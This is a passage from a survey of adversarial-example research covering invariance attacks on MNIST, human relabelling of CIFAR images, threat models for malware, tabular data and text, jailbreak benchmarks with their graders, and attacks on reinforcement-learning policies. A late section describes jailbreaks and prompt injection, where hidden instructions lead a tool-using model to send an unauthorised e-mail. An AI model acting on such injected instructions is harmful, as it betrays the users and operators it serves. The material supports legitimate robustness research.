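2. Each image x has a smallest class-changing perturbation. Its size, ε*(x), is the smallest ‖r‖ for which people would give x + r a different label. Images that people cannot label at all do not count.
3. Under the chosen distance, some image with the same true label as x lies farther away than ε*(x).
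4. If the budget is smaller than ε*(x), robustness within the budget does not protect that more distant image, and the classifier may get it wrong.
5. If the budget is larger than ε*(x), a classifier that is robust at x must give the old label to an image that now belongs to another class. That image is an invariance adversarial example.

In Goodfellow's digit examples, the noisy 4 is an L2 distance of about 4.8 from the original, but the closest 4 and 9 are only 2.83 apart. A classifier that keeps the label "4" for every image within 4.8 of the 4 in that pair will mislabel the 9. If it is robust only up to a distance of 2, it may not recognise the noisy 4.

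Steps 4 and 5 differ in strength, because an error is certain when the budget is too large but only possible when it is too small. The argument therefore shows that robustness within a norm ball cannot guarantee that a classifier avoids both problems. A classifier can still avoid both, since a perfect one would label the noisy 4 and the 9 correctly.

### What an aligned distance would have to do

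A better distance might seem to solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for every input x, every input with the same label is closer to x than any input with a different label:

D(x, x₁) < D(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a classifier that is always right. Suppose we have an aligned distance for digits. We store one labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the closest one. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that the stored 7 is closer than the other nine examples, so this nearest-neighbour classifier never makes a mistake.

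Conversely, we can use a perfect classifier to define an aligned distance. The distance between two inputs is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance treats all pictures of cats as identical. With a budget of 0.5, robustness under it would mean giving the right label to every image in the same class as the original, which is the whole classification task.

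Alignment is a very demanding condition, because inputs near the border between two classes can violate it even in a simple task. Suppose the inputs are numbers and the true label is their sign. The number 5 has the same label as 0.1 but is 4.9 away from it, while −0.1 has the other label and is only 0.2 away. Ordinary distance is therefore misaligned for this task, even though checking the sign solves it perfectly.

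The same happens with digits. A tiny change to a 4 whose top is almost closed can make people stop reading it as a 4. Alignment requires every other 4, in any handwriting, to be closer to the original than the changed version is. No Lp norm can satisfy that. People's sense of similarity would probably fail too, because they would find the original and the changed version more alike than two 4s in different handwriting.

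So misalignment in this sense doesn't show that a distance models perception poorly. The lemma is also less surprising than it sounds, because the definition already requires the distance to separate the classes. In practice, a weaker condition is enough. Robustness within ε doesn't conflict with the true labels if every test image is farther than ε from any image that people would label differently. Experiments are needed to determine whether the usual budgets meet this condition.

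### MNIST digits that people read differently

Under L-infinity, the closest 4 and 9 that Goodfellow found are 0.76 apart, so the image halfway between them is 0.38 from each. A classifier robust to perturbations of up to 0.4 around both images would have to label the halfway image both 4 and 9. Perturbation budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 were nevertheless common in work on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which existing methods achieved strong robustness.

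Their automated attack does not use the classifier under test. For each digit, it searches for a match among training images with other labels, which it first rotates by up to 20 degrees, shifts by up to 6 pixels, shears or resizes. For L-infinity, it moves every pixel of the original towards a suitable match, within the budget. For L0, it finds the closest match, groups the pixels that differ substantially into clusters and tries changing only some of the clusters. It then uses a generative model to select the result that looks most like a digit of the new class. This selection halves the number of changed pixels on average.

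The team ran the attack on 100 random test digits for each norm. One team member also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 images, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| Images | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
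| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful L0 attacks changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. The automated search missed many class-changing perturbations, as the difference between 37% and 88% shows, so its success rates understate how common these perturbations are.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested classifiers on the perturbed images that people labeled differently from the originals. The table shows how often each classifier's output matched the new human label.

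| Classifier | L0 | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained with PGD, L-infinity budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained with PGD, L2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended network did best in every column, although ordinary attacks reduce its accuracy to zero. By the usual measure, Binary-ABS has 60% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.4, but it matched people's labels on only 8% of these images. The L-infinity percentages come from small samples, because few of the attacks changed the label people gave.

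One classifier has a certified bound, a proof that no perturbation of L-infinity size up to 0.4 changes its correct answer on 87% of the test digits. On the automated images with that budget, its labels matched the original ones 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 60% of the time (63% in another passage of the paper). On the hand-made images, its labels matched people's 12% of the time. People had switched to a new label on 88% of those images, so a classifier that never changed its output would be expected to match them at the same rate. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, which were no longer the right ones.

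Tramèr and colleagues tested how this depends on the training budget by training networks with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed less with people on the invariance examples, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. The harmful invariance therefore extended beyond the training budget, but robustness to ordinary attacks did not. A network trained at 0.3 kept 92% accuracy under PGD at that budget but only 7% at 0.4.

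Such training can succeed because a test set covers only a narrow range of images. In MNIST, for example, the count of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, and small changes to each pixel hardly affect the count. The count doesn't make a digit an 8, but a classifier can rely on it, ignore the strokes that people read, and still score well on robust accuracy.

Training on rotated and shifted digits as well as attacked ones brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but the networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one. A follow-up, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of attack when training includes both at once. It also reports that the algorithm from earlier work often mislabels the images it generates, so people had to label them.

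### Natural images at the usual budgets

The MNIST results use an L-infinity budget of 0.4, about 13 times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs, so they do not show that standard benchmarks have the same problem. The view that 8/255 leaves the true label unchanged on CIFAR-10 was based on example images.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used human labels to test whether small perturbations change the right answer. They had trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images, and the three people later labelled the unaltered versions.

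The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%. The team classed an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. The network and most of the people chose the same wrong label for 39% of these, and the rest showed no clear object.

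| | All attacked images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

About 28% of the network's recorded failures were on images that people could not read correctly either. Most of its failures were still genuine errors, and a 17-point gap remains after removing the invalid images.

The estimate of 90.46% is rough. The attack targeted the network, so the figure does not measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them. The labellers belonged to the research team, and nobody checked the other 7,371 attacked images, some of which people may also misread. But the same people also misread more than a tenth of the 2,629 images in their unaltered form, so the attack accounts for only about six of the 9.5 points by which people fell short of 100%.

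Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that, as networks and training data grow, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, close to the estimate for people. They take this as support for a real limit on accuracy on this benchmark. The agreement is suggestive, but each number depends on a long extrapolation or a strong assumption.

The earlier view that 8/255 is harmless may have been reasonable for the networks of its time, but attacks on more robust networks tend to produce changes that are meaningful to people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed online participants altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. With an L2 budget of 30, perturbations computed on a network trained to resist attacks caused about 90% of answers to differ from the original label. Perturbations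 of the same size computed on an ordinary network had very little effect.

That budget is ten times the one used to train the robust network, so the study does not show that labels change at the usual budgets. But the share of invalid images did depend on the network under attack as well as the budget. A budget that works for testing weak networks may become too large as networks improve.

There is also some evidence for CIFAR-100, but it is much weaker. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two images attacked within 8/255. Given a short list of labels, most people labelled the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the network did. Fort had helped to develop the defence under attack, and two images are little evidence of how often this happens.

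Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked the same defence with a budget of 8/255 and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 14%, compared with 48% under AutoAttack. Some of their perturbations clearly resembled the new class, but others did not. They corrected an earlier version of their attack after Fort found that it had exceeded the budget by up to 20 times. Perturbations that large could change the true label of almost any image.

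### Smaller budgets and what they give up

One solution is to choose a smaller budget. If ε is below ε*(x) for every test image x, no invariance adversarial example exists within the budget. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions then agree for every altered image that people can label, and the usual measure of robust accuracy counts only real errors.

Because ε*(x) varies from image to image, a single budget has to be small enough for the image with the lowest value. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a perturbation of small L2 size can completely cover a small object. In one of their examples, a perturbation of L2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise. A budget small enough to exclude the pineapple change also excludes this harmless noise.

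A small budget therefore excludes many changes that a classifier should withstand. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* measured this on CIFAR-10 for budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. Gradient attacks at 16/255 can change the true label, so at that budget the table uses Square Attack, which usually leaves the label unchanged. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness.

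| Training method and budget | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 32.3% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 27.8% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 18.9% |

The networks trained at 8/255 misclassify nearly three quarters of the images under Square Attack at 16/255, although people would usually still recognise the images. Doubling the perturbation limit in training raises the PGD network's accuracy under this attack by about 6 points but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points, and the TRADES network gets worse in every column. The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to contradictory training labels. For example, a perturbed image of a frog may look partly like a deer but still be labelled "frog" in training.

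The paper's method treats two kinds of attacked image differently. For images meant to keep their true label, the attack must keep the LPIPS distance from the original low. For images that may have changed class, the training target is a mixture of the network's outputs on the original and on a more strongly attacked version. LPIPS could not separate the two kinds when it was based on an ordinary AlexNet, but it could when based on an adversarially trained network.

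Bartoldson and colleagues suggest keeping the budget and removing the invalid images from the benchmark. This corrects the score of the network they tested, but an attack on a different network produces different images, and people would have to check those too.

A small budget also gives no information about where a classifier's boundaries lie outside the ball. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps with large changes that leave the classifier's label unchanged. Reznik and colleagues studied a related question with four classifiers trained at 4/255. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, such as a picture that one labeled a lion and the other a container ship. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures.

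Each classifier matched people's choices 49 to 51% of the time on the pictures designed to split it from another, whereas the majority vote of other participants matched them 85 to 87% of the time. Exactly one classifier in each pair can match a given answer, so the average had to be 50%. One classifier could still have come out clearly ahead, but none of the four did. The team also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in creating the pictures. These matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between people, and the more robust ones did not match people significantly better.

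## Attackers who do not need to stay close to an original

Evaluators set a budget so that they can assume the true label has stayed the same, but an attacker doesn't need that assumption. A spammer doesn't care how much a message differs from an earlier e-mail, as long as it reaches the inbox and the recipient can read it.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) used this difference to criticise defence research. They define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, which requires neither an original input nor a distance. They found that well over fifty recent defence papers used narrower rules, under which the attacker starts from a randomly drawn input and must stay within a fixed Lp budget. Many of those papers cited security as their motivation, but Gilmer and colleagues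 knew of none that used these rules to secure a real system.

### Five limits on an attacker

They sort attackers by what the attacker has to preserve:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input and must change it so slightly that a person cannot tell the two versions apart. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker faces this limit and found no compelling example.
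- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker starts from a given input but may change it visibly. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. They can crop the picture or add a large border, because the viewers only want to follow the fight.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may create any input that seems ordinary to a person. For example, a television advertisement could contain sounds that a voice assistant interprets as an order to buy something, while people in the room notice nothing odd.
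- Content-constrained input: the attacker may create any input that carries a certain payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and spammers often design it from scratch.
- Unconstrained input: anything goes. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show the camera whatever they like.

Unlike the advertisement, the spam and the thief's picture, the pirated broadcast has an original from which one could measure a distance, although cropping changes nearly every pixel.

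Attackers may prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But if no subtle change works, they can use an obvious one. The most common motivating example in the defence papers was a stop sign altered slightly to deceive a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, and that a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

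An attacker may be able to submit unaltered inputs until the network misclassifies one, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered images, so this takes about eight tries on average. It would take about 20 tries against a standard network with 95% accuracy, so the defence makes this attack easier.

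Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with this emphasis and recorded the objection in the paper. For security, it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and transfer it to other models, and FGSM finds errors in undefended networks very reliably. The right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear. If they supply a share p of the inputs, then

overall error = (1 − p) × ordinary error + p × error under attack.

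In one comparison that Goodfellow cites, a defended network had the lower overall error only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

### The case for small perturbations

Gilmer and colleagues criticize claims about security but accept that small perturbations can be worth studying for other reasons. If a change too small to alter what a picture shows still changes the classifier's label, the classifier must be relying on something other than what people look at. Carlini and colleagues add that machines already come close to people on many tasks when nobody tampers with the inputs, so measuring robustness can reveal progress that ordinary accuracy does not.

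Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness within a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It is necessary because an attacker who may make any content-preserving change may also make a tiny one, so a classifier that fails against tiny changes fails against this attacker too. This argument requires a norm ball small enough that every change within it preserves the true label. It also applies only to the worst case, since an attacker with few attempts and no access to the network may never find the tiny change.

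Gilmer and colleagues show that the condition is far from sufficient. They tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the best defence of its time within an L-infinity budget of 0.3. When they allowed arbitrary changes to the background but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of how it worked.

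### Unrestricted adversarial examples

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) turned the broad definition into rules for a proposed contest. A model receives an image and answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The attacker has full access to the model and may submit any image. An attack succeeds if all the human judges agree that the image clearly shows one of the two objects and the model confidently names the other. Each model must also correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images, which rules out models that always abstain. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win the main prize.

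These rules avoid the problem of changed true labels, because the judges label the submitted image itself and ambiguous images don't count. However, people have to check every attack, and the task must have clear answers. The contest also cannot show which of two defeated models is better, because a single confident mistake defeats a defence.

Other researchers use "unrestricted" more narrowly. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) applies it to large, visible changes to an image that people still recognise. Fazlija and colleagues, whose participants noticed the changes made by all six attacks in their study, require every example to derive from a reference image. Their definition excludes images that an attacker generates from scratch, which the bird-or-bicycle rules allow.

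### Programs that must keep working

Many malware detectors first use a feature mapping φ to turn a program z into a list of numbers φ(z), and then classify that list. The numbers might be ones and zeros that record which permissions the program requests. An attacker can compute a perturbation δ of this list, but then needs a working program whose features are φ(z) + δ, and such a program may not exist.

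Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, replace the norm with four conditions:

- The attacker must be able to make the change. They may, for instance, be able to add code but not remove it.
- The program must keep its function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so a set of automated tests stands in for equivalence.
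- The program must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive automatic preprocessing, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Meeting these conditions usually alters other features. A new function call may need parameters and a library, which the detector also records. The final features are therefore φ(z) + δ + η, where η stands for these side effects. They can make the program look either more or less malicious.

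Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the program can exist only if some perturbation of the feature list, within the domain's limits, fools the classifier. Such a perturbation is also enough if the attacker can produce every permitted change in the features. Attackers can do this with images because they can set each pixel independently. Researchers working on images could therefore treat finding the perturbation and carrying out the attack as the same problem.

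The idea of a smallest change can survive without a norm. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack on a real object as

minimise the number of steps in T

subject to C(φ(T(z))) = t, with T(z) meeting the conditions of the domain.

Here T is a sequence of permitted edits and t is the label the attacker wants. One edit may change a single feature or thousands, so the shortest sequence can produce a large perturbation under any Lp norm.

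Realistic attacks are slow. In the malware experiments, an attack that edits real programs needed 45.3 seconds per example, over 22,000 times as long as the 0.002 seconds PGD needed. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on the faster, unrealistic examples protects a model against the realistic ones. It did for detecting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, but brought little or no benefit for text and malware. The unrealistic malware examples had moved much less far than the realistic ones, and in different directions. At least in some domains, then, training within a norm ball is a poor substitute for knowing what an attacker can do.

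### Tables with rules

In a record of network traffic, certain flags can appear only if the connection uses TCP. If an attack adds such a flag to a record of another protocol, the record is impossible, and a system can discard it without running the classifier. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) adds such rules to the minimisation problem, so the attacker needs the smallest perturbation that changes the label, stays within the budget and obeys every rule. On network and phishing data, up to 82% of the examples from standard attacks broke the rules. Enforcing the rules raised accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

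Sheatsley and colleagues learn the rules from data. Their algorithm starts with every possible rule and deletes each one that some recorded input breaks. If two yes-or-no features agree in every record, the remaining rules require them always to agree. A rare but valid input could break such a rule, and excluding that input would make the classifier look safer than it is, so they also look for the most permissive set of rules that the data support.

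Even a valid row may be implausible. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, give less weight to successful attacks that move a row too far. Their distance combines Euclidean distance for numerical columns with a count of changed entries for categories. Switching a category counts as 2, because one entry changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The threshold is

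2 × number of categorical columns + sum of the absolute medians of the numerical columns.

With two categorical columns and one numerical column whose median is 3, the threshold is 7. A success at a distance of up to 7 counts in full, one at 10.5 counts as 0.55 and one at 14 as 0.1. The threshold is generous, since an attacker could switch both categories, for a distance of 4, and the success would still count in full. According to the paper, the extra penalty for impossible categories applies only to rows beyond the threshold.

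*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) judges changes to an input by their financial cost instead of by how similar the result is to the original. The attacker's utility is the gain from a successful input minus the cost of producing it. If faking one entry costs €50, the attack is worthwhile for a fraudulent payment of €1,000 but not for one of €20, so the amount worth spending on changes depends on the input. The paper finds that defences that treat all inputs as equally important can reduce robustness against attackers who value some inputs more than others.

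### Text and the choice of constraint

Text is made of separate characters and words, so a reader who compares two different texts can always find the difference. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) propose four constraints that an attack may have to meet and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

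| Constraint | Altered line that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Same meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Correct grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Small edit distance | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| No reason for suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

Edit distance counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Turning "summer" into "winter" takes four replacements, while the "gonna" line takes about ten edits. A limit of five edits therefore allows the line with a different meaning and excludes the one with the same meaning. A constraint on meaning does the reverse. Keeping the meaning the same does not always keep the true label the same, however. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with its synonym "wherefore" can change the true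 label.

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with synonyms and are supposed to preserve meaning. In one film review, "surprisingly romantic ride" became "surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated their agreement that the meaning was unchanged at 3.28 out of 5 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, where 4 meant "agree". When the team tightened TextFooler's constraints to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The automatic checks may have rejected some acceptable rewrites, but the size of the drop suggests that most of the original successes depended on changes people would not accept.

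The constraints also affected which attack looked better. TextFooler had the higher reported success rate, but under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often.

### Language models and their graders

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a response the model would otherwise refuse. Rando and colleagues explain why jailbreaks have no natural norm constraint. An image attacker must stay close to the original image because the right answer depends on the input. But a rule that a model must never give certain harmful instructions applies to every prompt, so a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any other prompt.

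Success is also harder to define, because "harmful" has no formal definition, whereas a changed label is easy to check. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has gained nothing. Rando and colleagues call such attacks trivial and note that no general standard excludes them.

In practice, a grader decides, and the choice of grader can determine the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared several graders on 50 requests and three models. One counts every response that contains none of a list of refusal phrases as a success. Another is a language model that follows a written rubric. It checks for refusal (r = 1 or 0), rates how specific (s) and convincing (c) the answer is from 1 to 5, and computes

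score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

A score above 0.5 counts as a success, so an answer with s = 4 and c = 3 passes with 0.625. Attacks that translate the requests had a success rate of 96.0% under the phrase list and 2.7% under the rubric. In 31 of the 50 responses selected for review from one model, the model had translated the request back instead of answering it.

More attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 1%, the chance is about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers state their definition of success, validate the grader and compare attacks using the same number of responses.

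In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separate what an evaluator wants to know from what the grader records. Their threat model consists of an ideal criterion for which responses count as undesirable, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The grader only approximates the ideal criterion, just as a test set is only a sample of the requests. Two success rates are comparable if they are valid measurements of comparable quantities. The success rate for the best of many attempts and the rate for a single attempt don't measure comparable quantities, much like two-year survival under one medical treatment and three-year survival under another.

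Automatic graders often misjudge whether a response is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four graders with more than 6,000 human labels and finds that they do only slightly better than chance on average. Much of the apparent success of some attacks came from harmless responses that a grader had mistaken for harmful ones. But the human labellers saw only responses that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful. This excludes many plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the result probably understates how accurate graders are over all responses. The paper proposes a smaller benchmark, ReliableBench, limited to requests on which graders are more consistent.

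*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a successful attack as one that produces a response violating a written assessment standard. Each model receives 264 original requests in plain form and again as jailbreaks, with no limit on the distance between the two versions. The "resilience gap" is the difference between the rates of unsafe responses to each. Across eight models, the rate rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbreaks, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

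A small gap does not mean a model is safe, because a model that gives unsafe answers to 40% of requests in both forms has a gap of zero. Three of the larger models had negative gaps, possibly because they failed to understand the altered requests or refused them for looking like jailbreaks. Grading errors also affect the gap. Maple and colleagues found that their automatic graders tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. If the graders do this to a fixed share f of safe responses and miss no unsafe ones, the measured gap is 1 − f times the true gap. If jailbreaks change the style of responses, f may differ between the two conditions, and the measured gap could then be too large or too small.

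Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific progress study narrower, formally defined problems, like those the Lp ball once provided. They mention limits on the length of an added prefix or on how far a sentence may change, but also report the opposing view that such limits would bring back toy problems the field has outgrown. Some attacks on language models already have a clear criterion for success. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while it carries out a task with software tools. The attacker may want the model to take an unauthorised action, such as sending an e-mail, and a program can check whether it did.

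## From changed labels to changed actions

A classifier's label for one image does not affect which image comes next, but when a program plays a video game or steers a robot, each of its many choices affects what happens afterwards. Researchers have applied the minimal-perturbation problem to such programs by treating each choice as a classification, with actions in place of labels.

### States, actions and rewards

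In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The program that controls one paddle is the agent. At each step it receives an observation of the screen and takes an action, such as moving the paddle up or down. The state is the game's actual situation, including where the ball is and where it is heading. The agent receives a reward of +1 when it wins a point and −1 when it loses one. A full game is an episode, and the return is the total reward over the episode. Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the return lies between −21 and +21. This kind of problem is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

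A policy is a function that chooses an action from what the agent observes. In most of the Atari experiments, the policy is a neural network that takes the last four screens as input, because a single screen would not show which way the ball is moving. Each screen is reduced to 84 × 84 grey values, so the input has 28,224 numbers, which an attacker can perturb like the pixels of a photograph. A deterministic policy always takes the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and draws one according to those probabilities.

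The Q-value Q(s, a) is the estimated total future reward of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a point won 50 steps from now is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard training rule, which repeatedly moves Q(s, a) towards

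reward received + γ × highest Q-value in the next state.

A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Q-values thus have the same role as a classifier's logits, but they also estimate the future reward from each action. If "up" has a Q-value of 0.8 and "down" has 0.3, the network estimates that moving down would earn half a point less than moving up.

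### The nearest observation with a different action

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, adapts Carlini and Wagner's formulation to policies. For an observation s, the attacker looks for the altered observation ŝ that solves

minimise ‖ŝ − s‖ₚ

subject to argmaxₐ Q(ŝ, a) ≠ argmaxₐ Q(s, a), with ‖ŝ − s‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here argmaxₐ Q(s, a) is the action with the highest Q-value at s. The problem both minimizes the perturbation and limits it to a budget. If no observation within the budget changes the action, the problem has no solution. Otherwise, the budget has no effect on the solution.

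An earlier paper, *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020), calls the size of the smallest action-changing perturbation the robustness radius of the policy at state s, noting that the policy acts here as a classifier of states. The radius for a whole environment is the smallest over all states, so a single state can determine it, even one where the choice of action hardly matters. When the ball in Pong is far away, for example, moving up and staying still may be equally good, and a tiny perturbation can switch the policy from one to the other without lowering the score.

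The linear formula from the section on minimal perturbations estimates the radius as the gap between two Q-values divided by the dual norm of the difference between their gradients. Suppose the Q-values are 0.80 for "up", 0.79 for "stay" and 0.30 for "down", and the dual norm of the gradient difference from "up" is 1 for "stay" and 10 for "down". The estimated distance is then 0.01 to the boundary with "stay" and 0.05 to the boundary with "down". The smallest perturbation that changes the action makes the agent stay, which reduces the return by 0.01 according to the network's Q-values. A perturbation five times as large makes it move down, which reduces the estimated return by 0.50.

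As with classifiers, attacks give upper bounds on the radius, and other methods prove lower bounds. *CROP* (2021) smooths the Q-values by averaging them over random noise in the observation, which limits how fast they can change as the observation changes. The gap between the two highest smoothed values gives an L2 radius within which the action cannot change. More noise lowers this limit but also narrows the gap, so the radius may shrink. The guarantee applies to the smoothed policy, not the original one. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains the Q-network to make these radii larger.

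### Parts of the problem that do not carry over

| Classification | Sequential decision-making |
|---|---|
| Image | Observation |
| Label | Action |
| Classifier | Policy |
| Logits | Q-values or action probabilities |
| True label | No counterpart |
| Independent test images | Observations that depend on earlier actions |

Nobody has labelled the correct action for every screen of Pong, as a test set does for images, so attacks use the policy's own choice as the reference. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) treat the action with the highest Q-value as the "correct" label, which lets them reuse defences designed for classifiers. An attack then succeeds if it changes the policy's action, which is the prediction-change definition. Under this definition, a policy that always moves the paddle up has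 an infinite robustness radius, although it loses nearly every point.

Changing the reference action can help the agent if that action was already a mistake. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, makes this objection to any definition based only on a changed action, and uses the return to decide whether a perturbation does harm.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds the exact minimum change to a state that makes a policy act differently, in small games whose states are short lists of facts. It uses this minimum to explain decisions, not to attack. In the game Taxi, a taxi on a grid has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The distance between two states is the number of squares between the taxi's positions, plus 1 for each other fact that differs, such as the passenger's location. The search starts at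 the current state and works outwards one unit at a time until it reaches states where the policy acts differently. It also records the connected region of states in which the action stays the same.

In a state where the taxi should pick up the passenger, an untrained policy drove into a wall and took the same action throughout a region of nine states. A fully trained policy correctly picked up the passenger, but its region had only three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger rightly changed the action, because there was then nobody to pick up. In another state, the trained policy correctly drove south, and the region had 125 states. The minimal distance was 1 for both of the trained policy's decisions, so it did not show the difference in region size. A small region can be a sign of precision or instability, depending on the state.

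The user also decides which facts make up a state, and this determines the distance. Moving the passenger across the whole grid counts as a distance of 1 if the passenger's location is stored as the name of a stop, but if it is stored as a pair of coordinates, each square moved adds to the distance.

### A false picture of an unchanged world

The changes in Taxi alter the state itself, so the right action can change too. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who alters only what the agent observes, while the game continues from its true state. The right action therefore depends on where the ball really is, whatever the altered screen shows.

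Judging an attack by the points an agent loses removes one difficulty with classifiers, where a perturbation can change the right answer. In one Pong example from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the perturbation draws a fake ball below the real one. A person who saw only the altered screen might also move towards the fake ball. The attack still succeeds, because the agent misses the real ball and loses the point.

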